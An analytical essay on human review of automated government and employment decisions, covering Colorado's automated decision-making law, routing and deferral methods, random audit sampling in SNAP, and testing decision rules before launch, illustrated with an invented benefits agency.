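Authority is probably the easiest element to check, since an organisation can show who is able to change a result. But authority can be partial. Staff on the child-welfare hotline sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to override the risk score, so a strict reader might say they lacked it.

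Training is a weak sign of competence. In the Pakistani trial, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores even though they had trained in using AI. Colorado's bill goes further by requiring that the reviewer can learn the main factors behind the output and the system's known limits. This could help the official in the cleaner's case if the documentation describes how the software adds up pay by calendar month, but not if it lists only "monthly income".

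The requirement to consider other information matters most for isolated errors, because a reviewer who sees only the output has nothing to compare it with. Colorado's phrase "primary evidence" seems to include the cleaner's payslips, which show two separate paydays. But the evidence must also be "available", and an agency that receives only monthly totals could argue that it has no payslips to consider, even though it could get them by writing to her. Requiring reviewers to consider evidence therefore protects people much less if nobody is required to collect it.

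No column sets a minimum time, although a regulator could still treat a very short review as a sign that nobody analysed the file.

Independence is the hardest element to prove. Under Colorado's bill, the reviewer "does not default to the system output", but a reviewer who agrees with the output may have defaulted to it or reached the same answer independently. The invented agency's software is right in 95% of cases, so a flawless official who had never seen its output would still agree with it 95% of the time. An official who approved every output would agree 100% of the time, and that difference is hard to detect in a small sample of files. To tell the two officials apart, a regulator needs to see what they do when the software is wrong, which the files with planted errors would show directly.

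### Colorado: an output counts even when a person reviews it

Whether Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act applies depends on how much a system's output influences a decision rather than on whether a person is involved. The Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, covers outputs that "materially influence" decisions in areas such as employment, lending, housing, insurance and health care. The bill defines this as being more than a trivial factor in the decision and affecting the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) concludes that there is no general exception for human review. The firm adds that most outputs will be more than a trivial factor, since otherwise an employer would have little reason to buy the tool.

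It can be hard to tell whether an output influenced a manager who also read the application. Colorado's Department of Law proposed a presumption for such cases in its interim draft rules of 6 October 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), an output is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker sees a score, ranking or recommendation and the decision matches it. The employer can try to rebut this. In one of the draft's examples, a tool scores candidates for promotion, and the presumption applies even though the manager interviews everyone and reads their files.

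The Department adopted final rules in November. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that, under these rules, a tool may materially influence a decision in any of three situations:

- the person responsible for the decision reviews the output;
- the output filters, organises or narrows the information that people consider;
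- the organisation uses the output to make the decision without meaningful human involvement.

The firm's account does not mention a presumption or a way to rebut one, so it is safer to read the October examples as a guide to the Department's thinking than as a statement of the final rules. The firm expects enforcement to clarify what evidence will establish that a person decided independently. Until then, it suggests that employers record what each tool produces, how people evaluate that output and how they reach the final decision.

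A manager's signed statement that she used her own judgement is weak evidence, because people do not always notice when a suggestion has affected them. A view she recorded before seeing the score is stronger evidence, as is a history of departing from the score and giving reasons that refer to facts in the file. An employer could also have some managers decide without the tool and compare their choices with those of managers who used it.

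None of this helps much if the tool has already limited whom the reviewer considers. Barnes & Thornburg describes an employer whose tool ranks several hundred applicants and whose manager mainly interviews those with the highest scores. The manager may judge each interviewee independently, but she never forms a view of most of the other applicants, and hiding the scores from her wouldn't change that.

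So a Colorado employer gains little at this stage by adding a reviewer. It can stay outside the Act by using software that doesn't evaluate people. The bill excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate or present information for human review. That exclusion may be hard to apply, because software that summarises the cleaner's file and leaves out the dates of her two paydays could determine the result without producing a score or recommendation. The second situation in the adopted rules may cover some of these tools, depending on how the attorney general reads "organises".

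### A review for those who ask

When the Act applies and the outcome is bad for the person, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system to decide about people) must explain the decision and the tool's role in it. If the person asks, the deployer must also explain how to correct inaccurate personal data and offer meaningful human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", in the bill's words. The adopted rules specify when a company may decline a request, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. The October draft would have let companies use internal or external reviewers.

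Correcting data and reviewing a decision fix different mistakes. If an employer has reported someone else's pay under the cleaner's name, correcting the record may solve the problem. But in the payday case both payments are real and the dates are right, so she has no personal data to correct. The right to correct data does not extend to scores or predictions either. She needs a reviewer who is willing to count her income differently from the software.

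A public agency would probably not have to offer her a review. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the Department says the Act does not apply to state and local governments, though the Department encourages them to comply voluntarily when they provide essential services. Suppose the invented agency complies. In this illustrative calculation, 20,000 of its 100,000 decisions go against the claimant, including all 3,000 payday errors, and one claimant in ten asks for a review.

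At 30 minutes each, the 2,000 reviews take 1,000 hours, a twentieth of the time needed to read every file. About 300 of the requests come from people with the payday error. If the reviewers correct 60% of these, 180 people get their support back and 2,820 do not. The agency could still help the rest if someone noticed that the 180 corrected errors had the same cause, but the bill doesn't require a deployer to look for a common cause. Review on request also depends on people knowing their rights and having the time to use them. Huq makes the same objection to appeals.

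Colorado's approach therefore removes the incentive to add a token reviewer, but it also gives an organisation less reason to pay for a good review before a decision takes effect. An employer with an excellent reviewer for every decision has the same duties to notify and explain as one whose managers follow the ranking. Good review may still benefit the employer in other ways, such as fewer mistakes and fewer requests for reconsideration.

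### The rules' status and the objections to them

After Colorado adopted the rules, several steps remained before they became final. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), dated 27 November, the attorney general must first issue a formal opinion, and then the opinion and the rules go to the secretary of state. The rules become final twenty days after publication.

A lawsuit by the AI company xAI may delay enforcement. The company has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask a federal court to block the Act, though Moore & Van Allen notes that it may not do so. Under a court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion. The order does not change the date the Act takes effect.

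Business groups objected to the timetable and the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the start of the new duties. The Department had said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replied that a policy statement would not bind it later. He also asked for an analysis of compliance costs. If the state would not delay everything, he suggested starting with the most important duties, including human review. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that other groups, including some from the technology and banking industries, worried about conflicts with existing laws.

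Crenshaw also wanted the presumption narrowed to match the statute, whose definition requires an actual effect on the outcome. This objection has some merit, because a manager may reach the same decision as the software independently, and a good reviewer of good software will nearly always agree with it. But the bill expressly allows the attorney general to adopt presumptions on this point, and the employer holds the records that could show how a manager decided. Without a presumption, the state might have to prove what the manager was thinking, and a rejected applicant is in an even worse position to find out. A presumption seems reasonable if employers can realistically rebut it with the kinds of record described above, and much less so if no evidence would ever be enough.

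The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, by contrast, called for stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the October hearing.

### Why Colorado moved its duties closer to the individual decision

The 2026 Act replaced a law that Colorado passed in 2024 but never put into effect. The earlier law focused on algorithmic discrimination, where a system treats people unfairly because of a characteristic such as race or disability. Jones Walker lists the main duties that the new Act drops: companies would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination and report problems to the attorney general within 90 days, and deployers would also have needed a risk management programme and an annual impact assessment.

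Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 law with reservations about its effect on the technology industry. Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* describes two years of intense negotiations and a national debate over the law's approach before he signed its replacement. The new Act puts transparency first, leaves discrimination largely to existing law, and provides for dividing liability between the companies involved. It probably appeals to businesses partly because showing that a notice went out is easier than showing that they took reasonable care over a whole system. Jones Walker warns, however, that some of the remaining duties may be harder to carry out because they apply more directly to individual decisions. A company can write one impact assessment a year, but it needs trained reviewers whenever people ask for a review.

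The 2024 law also offered a defence to companies that followed a recognised risk management framework and found and fixed their own violations, for instance through testing or internal review. This gave them a legal reason to examine the system before anyone complained. The new Act has no such defence. Developers, the companies that build the systems, must still tell deployers about known limitations and significant updates, but they will not report a limitation that nobody has looked for.

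The old law might not have caught the payday error either. Its assessments covered discrimination, so a rule that miscounts four-weekly pay could pass unless the people it harmed were disproportionately from a protected group. Under the new Act, the first person to examine the error may well be an official responding to a claimant who has already lost her support.

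## Reviewing classes of decisions: routing and sampling

Class review gives an agency two main ways to look for mistakes without reading every file or waiting for claimants to complain. Routing sends some cases to a person and lets the rest proceed automatically. For an audit sample, the agency draws cases at random from a class and decides them again from scratch to estimate the class's error rate.

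### Why look at classes

Officials have limited time, and errors tend to cluster. At 12 minutes a file, an official at the invented agency reads five files an hour. In ten hours, she comes across about one wrong decision in an ordinary class and sixteen in the class with the faulty rule. If the agency spreads its reviewers evenly, they spend 90% of their time on classes that contain 36% of the errors.

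Reviewing a group of files can also reveal a cause that is hard to see in a single file. An official who opens only the cleaner's file sees an income above the limit, and may dismiss the two paydays as an oddity if she notices them. If she examines a hundred files from the same class, she will find about thirty like it and will probably ask how the software counts pay.

### Choosing which cases a person sees

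The agency can route cases by what is at stake, even without knowing where the errors are. Someone can lose their home if their housing support ends, but usually not if the amount changes slightly, so the agency might send every decision to end support to an official.

A related option is to review only adverse outcomes. At the invented agency, reading the 20,000 adverse decisions in the earlier illustration takes 4,000 hours instead of 20,000 hours, and those decisions include all the payday errors. But nobody looks for people the software wrongly approved, some of whom may later have to repay money they have already spent.

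The other common methods depend on the software's own uncertainty. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for passing a case to a person. In *ambiguity rejection*, similar cases in the training data had different outcomes, or the model is too simple to capture the real pattern. In *novelty rejection*, the case is unlike anything in the training data. A model can be good at detecting one and unable to detect the other. Many common models learn only to separate one outcome from another, and Hendrickx and colleagues point out that most of these contain no information about how typical a case is. The agency would usually need a separate check that compares each new file with past ones to catch unusual cases.

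### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an official reviews a decision that has probability *p* of being wrong. Her catch rate is *c* and her false-correction rate is *f*. We assume that an uncorrected error and a false correction each cause a loss *L*, and the review costs *k*. Review is worthwhile when its expected benefit exceeds its cost plus the expected loss from false corrections:

p × c × L > k + (1 − p) × f × L

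Rearranging gives the lowest error probability at which the agency should send a case to a person:

p > (k + f × L) / (L × (c + f))

With a loss of 2,000, a catch rate of 50%, a false-correction rate of 0.5% and a review cost of 10 (12 minutes at 50 an hour), the threshold is 20 / 1,010, or about 2%. The table shows how the threshold changes with the loss and the catch rate.

| Illustrative loss from one error | Reviewers catch 10% | Reviewers catch 50% | Reviewers catch 80% |
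|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 52% | 11% | 7% |
| 2,000 | 9.5% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 20,000 | 5.2% | 1.1% | 0.7% |

As the loss grows, the cost of the official's time matters less and the threshold falls toward f / (c + f), which is about 1% for reviewers who catch half the errors. If the software is wrong less often than that, these reviewers do more harm than good, however much is at stake.

The 2% threshold holds only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the agency reviews only decisions to end support, a false correction means paying someone who isn't entitled. If that costs 400 and a wrongful cut costs 2,000, the threshold falls to 1.2%, which is a reason to review adverse decisions more readily than favourable ones.

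The agency's ordinary classes have an error rate of 2%, so reviewing all their files barely breaks even. Routing helps if something in the files separates riskier cases from safer ones. Suppose an ordinary class has 10,000 files with 200 errors, and the agency can identify 1,000 files that contain half of those errors. Reviewing those 1,000 takes 200 hours and produces a net benefit of 81,000. Reviewing the other 9,000 takes another 1,800 hours and loses 79,000, because false corrections and staff time outweigh the benefit of the errors caught.

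But the agency corrects only about 50 errors this way, compared with about 100 if it reads everything. The people whose files are among the other 9,000 do better on average, but the 100 of them who received wrong decisions lose their chance of a correction. Someone who thinks each claimant has a right to have her own case examined will not accept a better average as a justification for this.

### From Chow's reject option to learning to defer

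In papers from 1957 and 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow developed an early version of this rule for machines that recognise printed characters. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) summarises Chow's rule as declining to classify an example if the most likely answer has a probability below a set threshold. The threshold depends on the loss from a rejection relative to the loss from an error. The agency's formula gives the same result if reviewers catch every error and make no false corrections. Its threshold is then k / L, or 0.5% in the example.

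Reviewers make mistakes, and *learning to defer*, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes this into account. A model learns both to make predictions and to decide when to pass a case to a human expert. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the best policy is to defer whenever the expert's chance of being right on a case is at least as high as the probability of the model's most likely answer.

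The agency's rule follows from this if reviewing costs nothing. A reviewed decision is right with probability p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − f), and an unreviewed one with probability 1 − p, so review makes a right decision more likely when p × c exceeds (1 − p) × f. Learning to defer estimates these quantities for each case instead of using one average for all cases, so its estimates could reflect that officials are good at reading payslips and poor at spotting missing documents.

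Recent work addresses problems that an agency would face in practice. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers how a system can choose the most suitable of several experts for each case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) covers the cost of training such a system, which must learn from decisions that experts are paid to make.

A reviewer's accuracy may also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they read correctly fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' system learns how an expert's accuracy changes over a session and sends the expert fewer cases when accuracy drops. They tested it by replaying the real answers of three people who had labelled pictures. Compared with a deferral rule that ignored time, the system raised overall accuracy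 by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. Their X-ray and hate-speech tests used simulated experts, and they exaggerated the radiologist's decline to make the methods easier to tell apart.

At the invented agency, if tired officials made false corrections 1% of the time instead of 0.5%, the threshold for review would rise from 2% to about 3%. Sending them fewer files would be efficient, but it would also reduce human oversight whenever staff are overworked. Mou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that experts should still be able to override the model, and an agency could also give tired officials time to rest.

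Long queues also raise the cost of sending a case to a person, and *To Defer or Not to Defer* (2026) treats that cost as dependent on how busy the reviewers are. If each extra file adds 10 to the cost by delaying the people waiting behind it, the agency's threshold again rises to about 3%. A fixed threshold would send reviewers just as many cases in the busiest month as in the quietest.

Routing can also change how well people review. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Too Much of the Same* that common deferral methods send people a disproportionate share of rare cases. In a set of chest X-rays, about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all test images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

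They then asked members of the public to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth, and analysed the answers of 226 people. Participants correctly identified 72% of smooth galaxies when these made up half the pictures, but only 62% when they made up nine-tenths. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies also fell when those were more common. People may expect a mixture of answers and begin to doubt themselves after giving the same one many times in a row, though the researchers describe their evidence for this as inconclusive. Sorting galaxies is very different from deciding on housing support, but if most of the files in an official's queue are correct decisions to end support, she might similarly start restoring support to people who aren't entitled to it. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven.

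### Why confident errors escape

Chow's rule works only if the probabilities are right. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates contain significant errors. A wrong decision that the software rates as 99% certain skips human review, and this happens every time the same kind of case comes up. Routing by confidence therefore tends to be worst at catching systematic errors.

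Suppose the invented agency's income limit is 1,800 a month and the cleaner earns 1,400 every four weeks. In the month with two paydays, the software records an income of 2,800. If the agency sends only borderline incomes to an official, it will not send this one, because 2,800 is far above the limit. The faulty rule makes a clearly eligible claimant look like an easy refusal.

Another problem with confidence scores from language models is that they can depend heavily on how the model is set up. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. She compared eight reasonable set-ups, which differed in choices such as whether the prompt included examples and whether the model wrote out its reasoning first. All eight had similar accuracy, between 68.2% and 70.3%, measured against topics assigned by human coders.

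She then applied one hypothetical routing rule to all of them, flagging any answer with a score below 0.99 for human review. The share of answers flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

In the default set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of answers for review. Of the unflagged answers, 83.6% matched the human coding, compared with 69.6% of all answers. The scores were therefore useful, but about a third of the mismatches were not flagged. When the model reasoned step by step, the rule flagged 0.9% of answers and missed nearly all the mismatches.

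Yorke warns that the procedure may have taken the score from a point in the text before the model reached its final answer, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. She also didn't observe any reviewers, and the human coders may have been wrong in some cases. But an agency could make the same technical mistake while its policy still required a person to review uncertain cases. The agency should at least check how many cases its rule flags, and check again whenever it changes the prompt or the model.

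Running several models and reviewing the cases where they disagree doesn't solve the problem either. In Yorke's experiment, all eight set-ups gave the same label to 908 questions, but that label differed from the human coders' for 191 of them, about a fifth. All eight used the same model, so it isn't surprising that they shared mistakes.

The agency also won't learn about these errors from the cases it routes to officials. As *To Defer or Not to Defer* notes, the system gets feedback only from cases that a person reviews. If the router never sends anyone with two paydays to an official, the agency can't learn from the officials' decisions that it should, however many cases they review. To find these errors, the agency has to have officials review a random sample of the cases it would otherwise let through.

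### What a random sample can find

If a share *p* of the decisions in a class are wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen decision is right is 1 − p. The chance that *n* of them are all right is (1 − p)^n, provided the class is much larger than the sample. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With an error rate of 2% and a sample of 100, this is 87%.

A sample with no errors doesn't prove that the class has none. If the class has an error rate of p, a sample of n decisions will contain no errors with probability (1 − p)^n. We can take the error rate at which this probability falls to 5% as an upper limit. For small error rates, this limit is about 3/n, so 100 correct decisions in a row are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

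| Sample size | Chance of finding an error if 0.5% are wrong | If 2% are wrong | If 32% are wrong | Upper bound if none found (3/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 64% | Over 99% | 6% |
| 100 | 39% | 87% | Over 99% | 3% |
| 150 | 53% | 95% | Over 99% | 2% |
| 300 | 78% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 1% |

The required sample size depends on the routing threshold. If review is worthwhile only above an error rate of 2%, the agency needs about 150 decisions without an error before it can be reasonably confident that a class falls below the threshold. Very rare errors require much larger samples. If an error happens once in 10,000 decisions but makes someone homeless, sampling will almost certainly miss it, and the agency would do better to route all decisions that could have that effect to human review.

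Reviewers can detect a common fault by checking very few files. In HMRC's Child Benefit programme, the number of wrongful suspensions was about a third of the number of enquiries. If officials had investigated ten randomly chosen cases before suspending anyone, they would have had about a 98% chance of finding at least one eligible family.

The hypothetical agency draws 100 decisions from each of its ten classes. An official decides each case again without seeing the software's output, and asks for any evidence she needs. At an hour per case, this takes 1,000 hours, a twentieth of the time needed to review every file. If the officials get every case right, they find about 32 errors in the class with the faulty rule and about two in each of the others. The counts might vary by chance from 23 to 41 in the faulty class and from zero to five in the others, but these ranges don't overlap.

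The hour per case matters because the agency's weaker reviewers, who spend 12 minutes on each case, would correct about four wrong decisions in the faulty class and one in each of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Sampling by class ensures that small classes aren't overlooked. If the agency drew 1,000 cases from all its decisions at once, a new scheme with only 500 decisions a year would contribute about five. But comparing classes reveals a fault only if the errors are concentrated in some of them. Suppose the 3,000 payday errors were spread evenly, with 300 in each class. Every sample would contain about five errors, and no class would stand out. The agency could still find the fault if officials recorded the cause of each error, because about 30 of the 50 errors in the samples would have the same cause.

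### Food assistance: a sample with money attached

The United States has used audit samples for decades in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people on low incomes buy food. The federal government pays for the benefits, but states decide who qualifies and how much they receive. Each month, states randomly select participating households for review, about 50,000 a year in total, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2023). State staff interview the participants, examine their circumstances in detail and determine whether the benefit was correct. Most of the original decisions are not fully automated, but the same method works for decisions made by software.

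Federal reviewers then check a subsample of each state's cases, which makes it harder for a state to improve its figures by reviewing its own cases too leniently. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, set a target of 150 cases for the smallest states and 400 for the largest. According to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*, the department combines the state and federal reviews in a regression analysis to calculate each state's payment error rate, which counts both overpayments and underpayments.

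The national error rate was 10.93% in fiscal year 2024 (USDA, 2025) and 10.62% in fiscal year 2025 (USDA, 2026). The 2025 rate represents $10.1 billion in wrong payments. Some of that is money that eligible families should have received and didn't, though USDA presents it as waste.

Under a 2025 law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, most states with a measured error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits from October 2027. According to WLRN's *Increasing SNAP error rates could be good news for Florida (really)* (2026), the state's share will be 5% for rates from 6% up to 8%, 10% for rates from 8% up to 10%, and 15% above that. For Florida, a 15% share would come to about $1 billion a year, so each step would add roughly a third of a billion dollars.

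States sample only about 1,000 cases a year on average, and many question whether so few cases represent everyone, according to the National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways*. As a rough illustration, suppose a state's true error rate is 9% and the measured rate is a simple share of 1,000 cases. By chance alone, the measured rate could be anywhere from about 7.2% to 10.8%, a range that includes all three steps. The official rate counts dollars rather than cases, so its margin of error may well be wider. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, likewise find that states' costs will change considerably from year to year by chance. A sample of this size can show that something is wrong, but it is much less suited to setting a bill in which one-tenth of a percentage point can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

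The law also delays payment for states with very high error rates, so a state near the threshold can save money by making more errors. Florida's rate was 12.97% in 2025, just below the 13.33% needed for a delay. But states can use their 2026 rate instead, and WLRN reports that Florida's unofficial 2026 rate was high enough to postpone its payments until the 2030 fiscal year.

WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) reports that the rate later reached 14.61%, and that a legislative effort to reduce errors appeared to have had the opposite effect. The legislature had provided $4 million for a contractor to use machine learning to find wrong decisions and their causes. But the state signed the contract in September 2026, and the latest figures run only to May, so they can't show whether the software works.

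Elsewhere the financial pressure may be helping. The Cato Institute's *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* lists 38 states with lower preliminary error rates in 2026 than in 2025. Cato, a think tank that wants Congress to keep the deadline, cites Indiana, which funded 65 positions on a central team that reviews additional cases before the state pays benefits. Indiana also added alerts for common causes of error, and its error rate fell from 9.77% to a preliminary 6.06%. Because the state made several changes at once, we can't tell how much the additional reviews contributed.

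An audit sample has to be unpredictable to the people being assessed. Virginia, for example, is funding a 14-person team to find and correct errors before federal reviewers draw their sample. Claimants benefit if the team works on all cases, but if it could predict which cases the reviewers would pick, correcting only those would lower the measured error rate and leave most claimants' decisions unchanged.

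Virginia also stopped accepting applicants' own statements of their income and expenses. Requiring documents should reduce wrong payments, but some eligible people will probably fail to provide the documents. APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026), from an association of human-services agencies, notes that the payment error rate does not measure denied applications or delays. States sample "negative" cases separately, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *7 CFR Part 275 Subpart C* (2023) requires, but the new cost shares depend on the payment error rate. A state can therefore reduce its bill by making fewer wrong payments, even if it wrongly turns away more people.

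Under the regulations on eCFR, quality control both provides information for corrective action and establishes how much a state owes. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, argues that Congress created the system in 1977 to diagnose problems rather than to punish. The two purposes conflict when staff cost their own state money by reporting an error honestly. The National Governors Association says that federal rules limit how closely a state's quality control team can work with the people who set its SNAP policy. This separation protects the independence of the measurement, but it can also delay the correction of a faulty rule.

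### Quality assurance in mass adjudication

Agencies that decide huge numbers of individual claims have long faced the same problem, even without software. In *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974), the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued that hearings and appeals alone could not make welfare decisions accurate, partly because many people who receive a wrong decision never appeal. He wanted agencies to manage the quality of all their decisions, and saw this as part of the fair treatment that the US Constitution requires.

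*Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader, Ho and Marcus, 2020) tested how well reviewing a sample of decisions worked at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits. The Board randomly selected about one decision in twenty for a quality team to check before it went out. Because the selection was random, the checked decisions could be compared fairly with the rest. The checks made no appreciable difference to how often veterans appealed or how often a court overturned the Board.

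The Board reported that well over 90% of its decisions were accurate, yet the court sent back most of the decisions it reviewed. These figures aren't directly comparable, because veterans are more likely to appeal bad decisions. But the quality team also defined error narrowly, and the Board had little reason to look for more errors because it used the results to demonstrate its own performance.

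This is evidence against one quality programme rather than against sampling in general. The study itself depended on a random sample, and it revealed a problem that the Board's accuracy figure had obscured. The Board lacked something like the federal re-review in SNAP, where people outside the agency decide some of the same cases again.

### The people outside the sample

The most serious objection to sampling is that it leaves almost every decision unchanged. When SNAP reviewers find an error, the state must repay the household or recover the money, according to FOX 9's *SNAP*. But Florida has about 1.26 million participating households, so if it samples about 1,000 cases a year, well over 99% are not reviewed. At the invented agency, the sample of 1,000 contains about 50 errors, 30 from the payday rule and 20 isolated ones. Correcting only those 50 would leave 4,950 wrong decisions in place.

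Defenders of sampling reply that once an agency finds a fault, it can reopen every case the fault affected. The invented agency can go back to the 10,000 decisions in the faulty class and ask for the payday dates. At 12 minutes a file, this takes 2,000 hours, and officials should find most of the 3,000 payday errors because they now know what to look for. Including the sample, the work takes about one hour per payday error corrected, compared with at least seven hours when officials review every file.

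The reply is convincing only if the agency actually reopens the cases. To do that, it needs records that identify the people affected, which it may not have if it stored only monthly income totals. It also needs the legal power to change old decisions and a budget to pay what it owes. An agency that has just discovered 3,000 mistakes has an obvious financial reason to correct the rule only for future cases. If it does, claimants may need a class action to get their money. Under SNAP's rules, for example, states with high error rates must submit a plan to address the root causes, but such a plan can prevent new errors without repaying anyone for old ones. An agency could address this by committing, before it draws the sample, to reopen the whole class if the number of errors with a common cause passes a set limit.

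Even then, reopening cases does little for people with isolated errors, because their cases share no feature the agency could search for. The sample finds about 20 of the 2,000 isolated errors, and the reopened files may reveal some of the 200 in the faulty class. The agency will find most of the others only if it routes those cases to an official or the claimants appeal.

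## Reviewing the decision rule and the system's limits

Auditors who sample decisions can find the payday error only after the software has cut people off, but officials who examine the rule before it runs may find it before anyone receives a notice.

### The case for starting with the rule

A faulty rule harms everyone it applies to, so one correction can prevent many mistakes. If the invented agency spends 200 hours testing and correcting its payday rule, it prevents 3,000 errors in the first year, using four minutes of staff time for each. When the stronger reviewers read every file instead, each error prevented takes about seven hours.

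A reviewer can also identify who chose a rule. Someone at the agency chose to count pay by calendar month, and the reviewer can ask that person which law permits it and what happens to people paid every four weeks. After launch, the blame tends to fall on the staff who handle individual cases. Green describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit after police facial recognition software matched the wrong man. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, although he had acknowledged the software was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the companies that supplied the software chose to put it into use, Green holds them more responsible than the investigators.

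### Who should approve a rule

American agencies must usually publish a proposed regulation, accept comments from the public and explain how the final version responds to them. The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that software lets agencies bypass this review. Programmers who turn a policy into code have to settle questions that the policy leaves open. If a law refers only to "monthly income", for instance, someone has to decide whether two four-weekly paychecks that arrive in the same month both count as that month's income. The programmer's answer works like a new regulation, but nobody outside the agency has had a chance to object to it.

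Citron's main example was Colorado's benefits system, where programmers had built more than 900 incorrect rules into the software. She wanted agencies to open their code to inspection, test it against cases with known answers and involve the public. She also wanted them to automate only decisions that follow fixed rules, and to leave standards that call for judgement to people.

Under Green's proposal, the agency first writes a report that justifies using the algorithm and gives evidence that any human oversight will work. The public or an elected body then reviews the report and must give approval before the agency can use the algorithm.

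The report has to show that the use does not cross a "red line", meaning that it is not so unjust that better accuracy could not make it acceptable. The agency then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests show that the algorithm can be trusted:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used only where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
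| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

After proper testing, the invented agency could automate adding up someone's pay, because that takes little discretion. Deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an interview takes much more.

Green wants developers to run experiments on how well people work with an algorithm before launching a system that combines the two. Developers would start with members of the public, who are quick and cheap to recruit, and then test the staff who will use the system. None of the policies in his survey required such experiments.

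His model for city approval is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's agreement before using it. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the public comment procedure that already applies to regulations.

City councillors can judge whether their city should use facial recognition, but they are unlikely to notice a mistake in how an agency's software handles paydays. A charity that advises low-paid workers might well notice it, as long as the agency publishes exactly how it counts income and not just a general description of the software.

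### From a draft rule to a stopping condition

The invented agency can first ask a lawyer to identify the legal provision that permits each step of the calculation. It can then run the rule on cases with known answers. Suppose officials have used payslips to decide 300 past cases from the affected class correctly. The rule would get about 90 of them wrong because of the payday fault.

Invented test cases take even less work. A single test claimant with two four-weekly paydays in one month would expose the fault, but somebody has to think of testing such a month. Staff who talk to claimants, and charities that advise them, are more likely than programmers to think of it.

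The agency also decides which cases and data the software may handle. It might allow the software to end support only when the payroll data include payment dates, and require that every other case go to an official. If a rule works for people with steady wages, the agency can then keep using it for them.

Limits on the number of decisions and the size of their effects restrict the damage from faults that testing misses. The agency might let the software reduce a payment by up to 10% but not end it, or cap the number of adverse decisions it can make in a month. These limits give people time to investigate a problem before it affects everyone, though they don't make any single decision more accurate.

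Any later change to the rule, the data or the surrounding software should go through the same tests, and a second person should approve it. The agency should record who made the change and why. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where staff don't think to record how their organisation set up and used a system. Monitoring an automated system is also harder than monitoring human staff. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) points out that auditors are used to asking people why they made a decision, and that rules produced by machine learning may be unreadable.

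Finally, the agency states in advance what will stop the software and who may restart it. In the earlier illustration, 20,000 decisions a year go against claimants, including the 3,000 payday errors. If all the affected employers pay on the same dates, these errors fall in one month, and that month's adverse decisions rise from about 1,420 to about 4,420. If the software has to stop at 2,000 adverse decisions in a month and the errors arrive steadily, the agency holds back about 2,420 decisions, including roughly 1,640 of the payday errors.

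If employers pay on different dates and the errors are spread evenly over the year, the agency makes about 1,670 adverse decisions every month and never reaches the limit. A limit based on past volumes can detect a sudden change, but not a fault that was already present when the agency worked out what was normal. The agency still needs test cases or audit samples to find that kind of fault.

### Robodebt: officials found the fault before launch

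Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare benefits. It began as a pilot in April 2015 and raised debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated how the scheme came about and made 57 recommendations.

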